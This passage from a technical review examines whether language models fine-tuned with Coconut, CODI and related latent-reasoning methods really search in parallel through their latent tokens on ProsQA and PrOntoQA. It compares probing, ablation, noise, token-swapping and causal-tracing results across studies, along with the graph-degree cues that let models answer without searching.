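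For each problem in the test set, Hao and colleagues calculated the probability of the most likely candidate and the combined probabilities of the top two and the top three, then plotted how each varied across problems. After the first latent token the three curves were well apart, so the second and third candidates still had a noticeable share of the probability. After the second latent token the curves were closer together. The researchers concluded that the model explores several paths in parallel at first and then concentrates on the most promising ones.

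This search discards branches as it goes, unlike the construction in *Reasoning by Superposition*, which keeps every node it has reached. Cui and colleagues likewise found that the range of possible next steps in Coconut does not keep growing as latent tokens are added, and concluded that the process is not exactly breadth-first search.

To explain why postponing a choice would help, Hao and colleagues compared each node's probability with its height, the shortest distance from the node to the end of a path. The model gave low nodes clearly different probabilities depending on whether they led to the answer, but the difference was less clear for high nodes. The choice is therefore easier if the model postpones it until its candidates are close to the end of a path. But the same relation could arise without search. If a node is one edge away from a concept named in the question, a single sentence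 states the connection, and the model can look it up.

### Whether the answer is already there

Dilgren and Wiegreffe retrained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They object that the written continuations in the worked example may look like a tree search without showing that the model needs one to find the answer.

They ended latent mode early, made the model answer immediately, and measured the probability and rank of the answer it would give after all six latent tokens. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, that answer's probability averaged close to one and it usually ranked first, however many latent tokens the model had received, including none. They conclude that the top candidate in the curves of Hao and colleagues is the model's final answer. On this reading, the curves show a model that settles on its answer early, without exploring alternatives in parallel.

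The identification cannot be right for every problem. In the worked case, lempus is one hop from Alex and rorpus is two, while the correct answer to a ProsQA problem is always at least three hops away. Neither top candidate can have been the correct answer, yet the model solved the problem after two latent tokens. The findings disagree because Hao and colleagues measured the next concept in a written solution, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured the answer.

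Their result still weakens the case for search. If the model can already give its answer, uncertainty about the next written step does not mean that it is undecided about where the path ends. Some uncertainty is appropriate, since a ProsQA problem can have several equally short correct paths and so may have more than one good first step.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used a probe that does not ask the model to write anything. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on ProsQA with Coconut's stages and applied vocabulary projection to the hidden state at each reasoning position. They kept only the probabilities of concepts in the problem's graph, rescaled them to add up to one, and sorted the concepts into four groups. In the puzzle about Ann, the groups at the first step would be:

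- **Correct next step:** fompus, which leads to the answer.
- **Wrong neighbour:** lorpus, which is also one hop from Ann but leads elsewhere.
- **Target:** timpus, the answer.
- **Other:** concepts that cannot be reached from the current node, such as yumpus.

A parallel search should give the first two groups most of the probability at the start, with the target's share becoming the largest only at the end. On five-step problems, the target had the largest share at every position in Coconut. When the same probe was applied to a GPT-2 fine-tuned on written chains of thought, the correct next step dominated the early positions, and the target had the largest share only at the last step.

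Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer that Coconut finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from one latent token to the next. They suggest that latent tokens might strengthen the answer when its probability starts out lower. They saw similar behaviour on PrOntoQA.

The contrast with chain of thought shows that the probe can detect step-by-step progress where there is some, and it also detects competing next steps in small models trained from scratch. The target's lead is unlikely to be a side effect of its appearing in the question, because the wrong answer appears there too but belongs to the "other" group. The model must therefore have told the two apart.

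### The same probe on models without recurrence

None of this explains why the words after the latent tokens look like a search. Aswal and colleagues tested whether that pattern depends on feeding hidden states back into the model, which is supposed to make the search possible. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on ProsQA in several ways and applied the same probe to each model.

The first control keeps Coconut's input format and training stages but replaces the latent tokens with pause tokens. A pause token's embedding is learned during training and is the same for every problem, so it carries no information from the previous position. The model can process all its pause tokens in one pass through its twelve layers, whereas Coconut needs a pass for each latent token. If feeding each latent state into the next position produces the search pattern, the pattern should be weaker or absent in the pause-token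 model.

Another control, the perturbed version, keeps the feedback but changes the order of training. Each training step uses the current stage with 70% probability and some other stage with 30% probability, so even late in training the model still practises writing out steps after only a few latent tokens. A pattern that comes from latent reasoning itself should still appear after this change.

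The models had similar accuracy on ProsQA: 98.0% for Coconut, 95.4% for the model with pause tokens and 96.0% for the one with the perturbed order. Aswal and colleagues also probed CODI, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on written solutions, and the original GPT-2 with no training on the task.

Aswal and colleagues based their probe on that of Hao and colleagues. After k latent tokens, the probe adds the word "Every" and computes the probability of each concept at depth k in the graph, or at depth 1 when k is zero. Aswal and colleagues calculated how often the most likely of these candidates leads to the answer. They also calculated the entropy of the probabilities across the candidates, scaled from 0, when one candidate has all the probability, to 1, when all are equally likely. With two candidates, an entropy of 0.47 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10.

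| Latent or pause tokens (k) | Coconut | Pause tokens | Perturbed order | Untrained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top candidate leads to the answer** | | | | |
| 0 | 63.8% | 65.1% | 90.7% | 81.3% |
| 1 | 65.1% | 64.9% | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| 2 | 63.2% | 71.6% | 89.1% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 70.9% | 57.7% |
| **Entropy of the candidates** | | | | |
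| 0 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Coconut starts with several candidates and then concentrates increasingly on the right ones, a pattern that Hao and colleagues interpreted as search. The pause-token model shows this pattern just as clearly, although it has no feedback. In the perturbed version, which has feedback, the top candidate is instead usually right at the start and becomes less reliable with depth. The order of training therefore affects the pattern more than feedback does.

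At k = 0, the original GPT-2, which had no training on the task, ranked a useful child first in 81.3% of problems, more often than Coconut did, so a high score on this measure may not be evidence of search. The trend with depth also calls for caution, because the set of problems changes from row to row. The measure includes only graphs with at least two candidates at the required depth, which leaves 461 problems at k = 1 and 182 at k = 4. Aswal and colleagues leave out k = 5 and k = 6, for which they had only 26 and 3 problems.

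The candidates' total probability raises a further doubt. After one latent token and the word "Every", all the children of the root together had a probability of 0.00 in ordinary Coconut, to two decimal places, and 0.97 in the perturbed version. The entropy of 0.47 in the ordinary Coconut row therefore measures how less than half a percent of the probability is divided among the candidates. The worked case of Hao and colleagues, in which lempus alone had 0.33, looks more like the perturbed version in this respect. The two versions probably differ because ordinary Coconut ends its training on problems with no written steps, so it no longer tends to write one after a single latent token.

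Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The pause-token model again matched Coconut. Its top candidate led to the answer in 67.0% of problems at k = 1 and 91.8% at k = 4, compared with 66.8% and 90.7% for Coconut. The reversal did not recur, as the perturbed version scored 91.1% at k = 1 and 91.2% at k = 4. There is therefore stronger evidence that the pattern can appear without feedback than that a change in training order reverses it.

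Coconut could still be searching despite the pause-token result. Two models can produce the same probabilities in different ways, and the pause-token model might also follow several branches within its twelve layers. But if a model without feedback gives the same readings, those readings cannot show that feedback carries a search from one latent token to the next.

### Why the readings disagree

Aswal and colleagues also projected the latent tokens directly, without adding "Every", and found no frontier. In the examples they decoded from the GPT-2-based Coconut and pause-token models, the top token at every position was the delimiter that comes just before the answer. CODI's latent tokens gave nothing coherent. Only the perturbed version changed somewhat from one position to the next.

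A direct projection shows what the model would write at that point. The last stage of Coconut's training always puts the answer after the latent tokens, so the delimiter is the natural continuation. A high probability for the delimiter fits with the findings of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who rescaled the probabilities of the concepts alone. Suppose the delimiter had 99% of the probability, the target 0.6% and all other concepts together 0.4%. After rescaling, the target would have 60%. Their probe shows which concept is more probable than the others, but not whether the latent token represents any concept strongly.

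Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that direct projection also covers only one token at a time. It can show at most a fragment of an invented name that takes several tokens. Having the model continue in words avoids this limit, because the researcher can multiply the probabilities of all the name's tokens.

However, adding the word "Every" changes what the model computes. It adds a position to the input, where the model runs through all its layers again with access to the whole question. The concepts it outputs may have been in the latent token, or the model may have just taken them from the question.

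Several results of Aswal and colleagues suggest that much of what the probe finds comes from the question. The readings at k = 0, before there is any latent token, are almost the same as those at k = 1. In the perturbed GPT-2, the children of the root have a total probability of 0.95 with no latent token and 0.97 with one. That model's latent tokens also hardly differ between problems, since their position in the sequence accounts for 99.1% of their variance and the problem for only 0.4%. Vectors this similar are unlikely to store the frontier of each graph, although small differences can carry information.

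Ordinary Coconut's latent tokens, by contrast, differ between problems but change little from one step to the next. Aswal and colleagues tried to predict each latent token from earlier ones and found that, for GPT-2 on ProsQA, no fitted model did meaningfully better than copying the previous token. A search frontier moving from a and b to c and d should change the tokens more than that. However, the tokens are not completely static, because a small neural network predicted the next state better than copying did in the few directions to which the answer is most sensitive.

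*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* describes an advancing frontier, but its analysis mainly concerns the small symbolic model from *Reasoning by Superposition* rather than a fine-tuned GPT-2, so it is not a counterexample.

A pattern that comes from the latent tokens still may not contribute to the answer. In the two versions of Coconut based on GPT-2, the frontier readings move in opposite directions, but accuracy differs by only two points. If Coconut solved ProsQA by gradually narrowing the candidates, a version without that narrowing should have done much worse, unless it had found another method.

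Vocabulary projection could also miss candidates that a model does hold, if the model stores them in directions of the hidden state that do not line up with any word. But Coconut is almost as accurate on ProsQA without its latent tokens, whatever they contain.

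## Whether the answer depends on the latent tokens

Removing or corrupting the latent tokens hardly affects accuracy on ProsQA and PrOntoQA for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fine-tuned with Coconut or CODI. But it lowers accuracy on arithmetic, so the same training methods can produce a model that depends on its latent tokens.

### Removing latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also made their models answer after zero to five latent tokens and compared each answer with the model's usual one, given after six. For each problem, they recorded the first match, the smallest number of latent tokens at which the model gives its usual answer. They also recorded the stable match, the smallest number from which it keeps giving that answer. Suppose a model's usual answer to the puzzle about Ann is "timpus". If it answers "timpus" with no latent tokens, "yumpus" with one and "timpus" with two or more,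 its first match is zero and its stable match is two.

They tested chain-of-thought models the same way, cutting the written solutions short by whole steps. The table gives the average stable match as a percentage of the model's latent tokens or written steps.

| Dataset and base model | Chain of thought | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA, Llama | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
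| PrOntoQA, GPT-2 | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| PrOntoQA, Llama | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GSM8k-Aug, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GSM8k-Aug, Llama | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the chain-of-thought models needed 47% to 98% of their written steps, while the latent models needed at most 4.0% of their latent tokens. That maximum was for CODI on ProsQA and amounts to about a quarter of a token per problem. Guessing cannot explain such low figures, because a model that guessed at each setting would often switch between the two candidates.

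The stable match measures agreement with the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Three other groups measured accuracy on ProsQA with and without latent tokens.

| Study | Training method and base model | With latent tokens | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Coconut, GPT-2 | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| Aswal and colleagues | Coconut, GPT-2 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
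| Aswal and colleagues | CODI, GPT-2 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Aswal and colleagues | Coconut, Llama | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Aswal and colleagues | CODI, Llama | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Cui and colleagues | Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT, both base models | 80.6% to 100% | Almost unchanged |
| Cui and colleagues | CoLaR, both base models | 77.5% and 98.2% | Close to 50% |

Cui and colleagues varied the number of latent tokens and found that accuracy stayed nearly constant for every method except CoLaR. The largest drop in accuracy for a Coconut model is 2.4 points, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured when they gave the model only the question. Aswal and colleagues found that removing the latent tokens turned one correct answer out of 500 into a wrong one for Coconut on GPT-2. On Llama, no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

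Without latent tokens, Coconut on GPT-2 still scores about 20 points higher than the no-CoT model of Hao and colleagues. Most of what the method adds on ProsQA is therefore in the weights and available before the first latent token. The models succeed even though Coconut's training never includes examples with neither latent tokens nor written steps before the answer. A large drop would have been harder to interpret than this stability, because the unfamiliar input alone could have caused it.

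Removing latent tokens also removes positions at which the model could do extra computation. To separate this effect from the loss of the tokens' content, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept all six positions and replaced each latent token with the average for its position over the validation set. An average vector contains nothing specific to the problem, so it cannot carry a frontier to the next step. Across Coconut and CODI on both base models, the replacement changed accuracy on the logic datasets by −0.1 to +0.2 points.

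### The contrast with arithmetic

The same replacement lowered accuracy on GSM8k-Aug by 5.8 points for Coconut on Llama and by 25.0 to 31.5 points for the other three models. Removing the tokens had a similar effect. Aswal and colleagues tested their models on the 1,319 problems of the GSM8K test set.

| Training method and base model | With latent tokens | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 35.7% | 7.7% |
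| CODI, GPT-2 | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut, Llama | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| CODI, Llama | 44.6% | 23.5% |

These losses rule out two simple explanations of the results on logic puzzles: that the tests can't detect a model's reliance on its latent tokens, and that Coconut or CODI always produces tokens the model ignores. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that the probability of the model's final answer rises with each latent token on arithmetic, but not on the logic puzzles.

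Even on arithmetic, the answer depends only partly on the latent tokens. Cui and colleagues found that CODI on Llama still solved about 30% of GSM8K problems with no latent tokens. Some of these problems need only one or two steps, which a model may be able to do while reading the question.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a milder intervention in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They set one latent token to zero, let the model compute the later ones as usual, and counted how often the final answer changed. They tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, most changed fewer than 10%. Larger base models changed fewer answers on both. They did not test graph puzzles, but their results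 fit the same pattern, in which latent tokens matter more when a problem requires a calculation the model cannot complete in one pass.

### Equal training for every way of answering

The removal results raise the question of why Coconut beats no-CoT and chain of thought on ProsQA. The models usually compared are trained differently. A no-CoT model never sees a written solution, while Coconut and CODI learn from every written solution in the training data. In some cases the latent models also train for longer. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 replication, Coconut made 50 passes over the ProsQA data, CODI made 40, and the two baselines made 25 each.

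To remove these differences, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single networks that can answer in three ways. They adopted the design from Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, who had used it for CODI on arithmetic. Each network minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L(latent) + L(written) + L(direct)

L(latent) trains the network to give the right answer after latent tokens, L(written) trains it to write out the solution and then the answer, and L(direct) trains it to give the right answer immediately after the question. The CODI versions also include CODI's matching loss. Markers after the question select the mode, so a researcher can compare all three on the same weights. Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the version of each network with the highest harmonic mean of the three validation accuracies, because a low accuracy in any one mode pulls that mean down sharply. On ProsQA, the networks scored as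 follows.

| Latent method and base model | No-CoT mode | Latent mode | Written mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| Coconut, Llama | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| CODI, Llama | 96.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |

Accuracy in the latent and no-CoT modes never differs by more than 0.4 points on ProsQA or 0.3 points on PrOntoQA. For Coconut, the two modes have the same accuracy on both datasets.

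Latent mode still beats written mode on ProsQA, by 1.4 to 7.4 points. The no-CoT mode has almost the same advantage without any latent tokens, so the advantage must come from not writing the steps out rather than from search in latent tokens. When the model writes out a solution, it can make a mistake at any step, and each wrong step becomes part of the input for the next. A direct answer avoids this risk, provided the network can work out the answer from the question. The advantage does not extend to PrOntoQA, where written mode matches latent mode in three of the four networks and beats it by 6.2 points in the fourth (CODI on Llama).

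The large gap between latent and no-CoT models in earlier work also appears to come from training rather than from the latent tokens. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 only to answer directly, it reached 76.0% on ProsQA. The direct mode of the three-way Coconut network reached 94.2%, although both models answer immediately at test time. For Llama, the corresponding figures are 87.8% and 99.8%. Training on solutions whose steps are gradually removed evidently teaches the network something it can use when it answers immediately. CODI, which doesn't gradually remove steps, raised GPT-2's direct accuracy by only 3.8 points. Results from the GPT-2 variants that Hao and colleagues trained also support this explanation.

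L(direct) weakens the comparison because it explicitly trains the network to answer without latent tokens, which may make the network less likely to use them in latent mode. The arithmetic results suggest that this happens. Coconut on GPT-2 scored 33.1% on GSM8k-Aug with only latent training, but in the three-way network the latent mode scored 22.1% and the no-CoT mode 22.4%. Equal scores in a three-way network therefore do not establish that an ordinary Coconut model makes no use of its latent tokens. The removal tests on the logic puzzles avoid this problem because they use models never trained to answer directly, and they give the same result.

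The arithmetic figures also vary between studies. For CODI on Llama, Cywiński and colleagues found that latent mode was 4.9 points better than no-CoT mode, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe found it 2.4 points worse. Both differences are much smaller than the 24.7 points that Shen and colleagues measured between separately trained models.

### Adding noise

A researcher can also corrupt the latent tokens instead of removing them. Cui and colleagues let the model finish its latent reasoning, added random noise to the latent representation, and had the model answer. The noise has a standard deviation of 100 in every dimension, so the noise vector is over 100 times as long as an average latent token in either GPT-2 or Llama. Both networks rescale the vector at each position before it affects other positions, so the noise wipes out the latent token's content without necessarily overwhelming the other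 tokens.

For comparison, they added the same noise to the last token of a written chain of thought, just before the answer. On ProsQA, accuracy changed as follows.

| Method | GPT-2, clean | GPT-2, noise | Llama, clean | Llama, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 97.8% | 89.0% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 80.8% | 80.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 80.6% | 75.6% | 100% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 77.5% | 46.8% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
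| Chain of thought | 81.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

Cui and colleagues take the contrast between chain of thought and the latent methods as a sign that the latent methods have learned shortcuts. The high scores of Coconut and CODI support this, because a model that read its answer from the corrupted vector could not keep scoring above 80%.

The chain-of-thought row is much weaker evidence. A model that had lost all its reasoning but could still write an answer would score about 50% by guessing between the two candidates. The chain-of-thought model scored 0.0%, probably because the noise also disrupted its ability to write an answer, for example by making it name neither candidate. The experiment therefore does not measure how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. CoLaR's scores of 46.8% and 60.9% are much closer to what we would expect from a model that can still answer but has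 lost the information it needs.

On GSM8K, where guesses are almost never correct, noise reduced the accuracy of every method. Coconut's accuracy fell from 34.1% to 3.8% on GPT-2, but only from 37.0% to 20.6% on Llama.

Corrupting latent tokens can lower a model's accuracy even when the model does not need them. In Aswal and colleagues' pause-token version of GPT-2, removing the pause tokens barely changed accuracy on ProsQA (95.4% with them and 95.6% without). But accuracy fell when they kept the tokens and removed the problem-specific part of each hidden state. Evidently, a network can solve the problem without these tokens, but misleading content in them can still cause errors. A test that corrupts latent tokens may therefore overstate how much a model relies on them, which makes the stability of Coconut and CODI on ProsQA stronger evidence that they do not rely on theirs.

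### Swapping tokens between questions

Swapping in tokens from another question avoids extreme values, because the model could have produced every vector itself. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, did this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, by far the largest in these experiments. They fine-tuned each model on PrOntoQA with either chain of thought or Coconut, which used five latent tokens. They then tested the models on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions on subjects from law to physics, and randomly swapped the latent tokens or the written steps between questions.

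| Base model | Chain of thought, original | Chain of thought, swapped | Coconut, original | Coconut, swapped | Coconut answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 23.1% |

Swapping written steps changed more than half of all answers and lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points, while swapping latent tokens lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the base model does the reasoning and that latent tokens at most bias it weakly in one direction.

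The test used MMLU, which limits what we can conclude about search. MMLU questions require knowledge of many subjects and have little in common with the rule-following puzzles on which the models learned to use latent tokens. A model might depend on its latent tokens for PrOntoQA but have nothing useful to put in them for a question about law. The comparison with chain of thought is also uneven, because written steps from another question may state that question's answer, which the model can copy.

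The latent tokens can still affect the answer, since the swap changed between 7.8% and 23.1% of answers. But accuracy barely moved, so about as many answers must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. That would be odd if the tokens held the results of useful reasoning about the question.

### Tracing the source of the answer

Aswal and colleagues emphasise that removing the latent tokens may not reveal whether the model used them, because neural networks often contain several circuits that can produce the same output, and when one is missing another may take over. A Coconut model could search in its latent tokens when it has them and find the answer another way when it does not. Removal would then leave accuracy unchanged even though the tokens had contributed to the original answer.

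They therefore used causal tracing, which tests the latent tokens while they are in place. It takes three runs of the model:

1. **Clean run:** the model answers the original question, and the researcher stores its hidden states.
2. **Corrupted run:** the model answers a partner question from the same dataset, which has a different answer.
3. **Patched run:** the model answers the partner question again, but the researcher replaces the hidden states at chosen positions in one layer with those from the clean run.

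If the chosen positions carry the information behind the original answer, the patched run should move back towards it. Aswal and colleagues measured this as

recovery = 1 − D(patched) / D(corrupted)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a run's answer probabilities from those of the clean run. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. A recovery of one means that the patch fully restored the original answer, and zero means that it had no effect.

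For Coconut on GPT-2 and ProsQA, restoring the whole question reduced the average divergence from 15.3 to 1.6, and restoring only its most influential position reduced it to 5.3. Restoring the latent tokens, either one at a time or all together, gave almost no recovery, and the same was true for CODI. But on arithmetic, restoring all the latent tokens at once gave the best recovery for both methods, better than restoring the question.

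This result is harder to explain by redundant circuits. In the patched run, the latent tokens come from one problem and the question from another, so the model's answer could match either one. On ProsQA, it matches the question. If the model normally took its answer from a search in the latent tokens, the patch should have shifted its output at least partly towards the answer to the problem those tokens came from.

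Causal tracing can miss small effects, though. Aswal and colleagues' perturbed version of Coconut, which mixes the training stages, lost some accuracy on ProsQA without latent tokens, but tracing showed no recovery there either. They suggest that averaging over the dataset may hide an effect that occurs in only a few problems. When they patched the outputs of the attention heads and the MLPs separately, instead of whole hidden states, the latent positions had a small effect on ProsQA.

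### Influence by degrees

Aswal and colleagues argue from such traces that latent tokens can influence the answer to any degree, so classing them as either "used" or "ignored" is too crude. They add that this influence may be confined to a few directions of the hidden state. To find these directions, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each latent token and kept the smallest set of directions that accounts for 95% of the gradients' size. They then removed or amplified each latent token's component along these directions, and did the same with an equal number of random directions as a control.

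On ProsQA, removing the sensitive part left accuracy intact, in line with the other removal tests. Amplifying it changed many answers in some models. For Coconut on Llama, one version of the test found a single sensitive direction out of 2,048. Multiplying the component along that direction by five changed 41.4% of the answers, and multiplying it by ten changed 93.0%. The same changes along a random direction altered no answers. The component normally makes up only about 1% of the latent token's length, so even the tenfold increase changes the vector by roughly a tenth. In CODI on Llama, amplification changed no answers, even at a factor of 100.

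The Coconut result shows that latent tokens can affect the answer, but not that the model uses them to pass along anything useful. Removing the component doesn't affect accuracy, so its normal value contributes nothing the model needs. Answers change only when researchers push the component well outside its normal range, and the new answer may not be the second candidate. For the question of parallel search, whether latent tokens help the model reach the right answer matters more than whether altering them can change the answer.

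Attention is an even less reliable sign of influence. Cui and colleagues show one ProsQA problem in which a Coconut model's answer attends mainly to words in the question, and one arithmetic problem in which it attends mainly to latent tokens. This fits the removal results. But Aswal and colleagues found that their pause-token GPT-2 attends to its pause tokens on ProsQA, although it answers just as well without them. Even GPT-2 with no training on the task attended considerably to such positions when Aswal and colleagues inserted them.

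Li and colleagues' experiments better support the idea of graded influence, although only outside graph search. When they set single latent tokens to zero, some tokens mattered much more than others, and in several models those in the middle mattered most. They also changed one latent token and measured how much this shifted the model's answer probabilities at each later token. If a frontier advances one hop at a time, each token should mainly influence the next. On GSM8K, written steps showed this pattern, but latent tokens often affected much later ones while bypassing those in between. In Coconut, early tokens often had their strongest effect on the last token. Arithmetic does not require a frontier, so this is not evidence against search on graphs.

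### Training methods that create dependence

Several changes to training make it harder for a model to bypass its latent tokens, or give the tokens a more specific function. CoLaR, which trains each latent token to match a compressed stretch of the written solution, has the clearest effect. Without latent tokens, its accuracy falls to about chance on ProsQA and almost to zero on GSM8K, and noise has a similar effect on both datasets.

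Cui and colleagues attribute this to the strength of supervision. Coconut and CODI are supervised more weakly, so the model can answer without using its latent tokens. However, SIM-CoT also supervises every latent token closely, and it barely depends on them on ProsQA. With noise it still scored 75.6% on GPT-2 and 97.6% on Llama, so a latent token can contain a written step without the answer depending on it. On arithmetic, close supervision does seem to make SIM-CoT more dependent on its latent tokens. Noise reduced its accuracy on Llama from 56.0% to 10.1%, while CODI, which this version of SIM-CoT builds on, fell from 55.6% to 27.5%.

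Relying on latent tokens also does not guarantee better answers. CoLaR's clean accuracy on GSM8K was 18.4% with GPT-2 and 25.2% with Llama, the lowest of the methods Cui and colleagues compared. On ProsQA it did well with Llama (98.2%) but reached only 77.5% with GPT-2, slightly below chain of thought. A CoLaR model that depends on its latent tokens may use them to follow only one reasoning path.

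The perturbed version of Coconut that Aswal and colleagues trained is a more ambiguous case. On GPT-2 and ProsQA, removing its latent tokens lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 91.8%. The model lost 32 correct answers and gained 11, a difference too large to attribute to chance. On Llama, the perturbed model scored 99.8% with or without latent tokens.

The drop on GPT-2 may reflect a comparison of latent reasoning with written reasoning, rather than with no reasoning. The perturbed model's training repeatedly returns to written solutions, so the model may write out the steps before answering when it receives no latent tokens. The arithmetic results fit this explanation. Removing the latent tokens raised the perturbed GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 30.8% to 39.1%, close to the ordinary chain-of-thought model's 41.9%. A model that answered immediately would probably not improve without its latent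 tokens.

Cui and colleagues changed the order of Coconut's training for a different reason. They had noticed that a fully trained Coconut model, if given fewer latent tokens than usual, tends to answer at once instead of writing out the remaining steps as it should. Like Shen and colleagues, they attribute this to forgetting between stages. In their scheme, stage k mixes examples from stages 0 to k, with those from stage i weighted by i + 1. In the last stage for ProsQA (k = 6), the weights run from 1 to 7, so a quarter of the examples have all their steps replaced by latent tokens and about 4% have a complete written solution.

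With this scheme, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k-Aug rose from 34.1% to 41.1%, even though the model still did all its reasoning in latent tokens at test time. On a version of the dataset whose solutions use ordinary sentences instead of equations, it rose from 24.9% to 33.5%. The revised model also wrote out the missing steps when it received fewer latent tokens. Latent tokens can thus be improved without changing the network itself.

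On ProsQA, the new mixture of stages was not enough to make the model depend on its latent tokens, so Cui and colleagues also changed the loss in the early stages. After the latent tokens, the loss covers only the next written step, not the rest of the solution or the answer. This prevents the model from practising going straight from the question to the answer while it is still learning the steps. The researchers tested each change with the same heavy noise as before.

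| Training | Clean accuracy | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original Coconut | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Examples from earlier stages | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Loss on the next step only | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Both changes | 93.6% | 4.4% |

The original model's score with noise differs from the 89.0% in Cui and colleagues' main comparison, where a GPT-2 model with the same clean accuracy lost almost nine points. But the difference is small compared with the fall to 4.4% when they made both changes. They conclude that making both changes removes the shortcut, though it also lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

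The model with both changes responds to its latent tokens in a way that the others do not. But its 4.4% accuracy with noise is far below chance, so the noise must have disrupted the form of the answer as well as any reasoning behind it. For instance, a corrupted latent token might lead the model to write another step instead of the answer, since a written step comes next in many of its training examples. Swapping latent tokens between ProsQA problems would be a cleaner test, because the vectors would stay within their normal range and a model that relied on them for its reasoning should drop to about 50%.

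## How a model can solve the datasets without searching in latent tokens

If a fine-tuned Coconut model answers ProsQA questions about as well without latent tokens as with them, it must be able to get the answer from the question alone. It might rely on surface cues, which are features of the text that correlate with the right answer, such as how often each candidate appears. Or it might follow the edges of the graph inside its layers while it reads the question.

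The groups that ran the removal tests don't settle whether the model searches inside its layers or relies on surface cues. Cui and colleagues attribute its success to surface cues, because ProsQA has simpler logic and more repetitive patterns than arithmetic, but they did not identify any particular cue. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call the model's method a shortcut, by which they mean only that it finds the answer in a single pass. Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that the model may search while it processes the prompt. The difference matters because a model that relies on surface cues does not search at all, while one that searches inside its layers could still be following many branches in parallel, though not in its latent tokens.

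### Degree cues in ProsQA

A node's in-degree is the number of edges that lead into it, and its out-degree is the number that lead out of it. *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) found that ProsQA's graph generator makes both useful for predicting the answer. The correct candidate tends to have a lower in-degree than the wrong one. Among the nodes one hop from the root, those that lead to the correct candidate tend to have a lower in-degree and a higher out-degree than the others.

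A ProsQA problem in Cui and colleagues' paper illustrates the first cue. The question is whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. Two sentences lead to "boompus" ("Every storpus is a boompus" and "Tom is a boompus"), and one leads to "gerpus" ("Every terpus is a gerpus"). The answer is "gerpus", which is four hops from Eva by the shortest path. A model can answer correctly by picking the candidate with fewer incoming edges, without following any of those hops.

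To test whether models use these cues, Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a small four-layer transformer from scratch on 400,000 problems of three to six hops. One answers immediately (no-CoT), one writes out its steps, and one has six pause tokens. The other two have six latent tokens and learn from the answers alone. One of these can read the question when it answers, while the other, the bottleneck model, can read only its latent tokens.

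They then tested the models on matched pairs of problems that differ only in a cue. For the candidate cue, they took one or two edges that are not on the solution path and redirected them to either the correct or the wrong candidate. The path and the answer stay the same, but the correct candidate has the higher in-degree in one version and the lower in the other. For the first-step cue, they gave the root two successors, only one of which leads to the answer, and moved other edges between the two. The correct successor has the typical pattern of edges in one version, and the wrong successor has it in the other.

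| Model | Effect of the candidate cue | Effect of the first-step cue |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | Strong | Little |
| Pause tokens | Strong | Little |
| Chain of thought | Minimal | Strong |
| Latent tokens, question visible | Small | Little |
| Latent tokens, bottleneck | Small | Little |

The candidate cue misled the two models that answer without written steps or feedback, and the first-step cue misled the chain-of-thought model, which has to name a successor in its first sentence. When that cue pointed the wrong way, the chain-of-thought model more often chose the wrong successor and gave the wrong final answer. All three models had been highly accurate on ordinary problems of three to six hops, so a model can score highly on graphs like those in ProsQA without searching.

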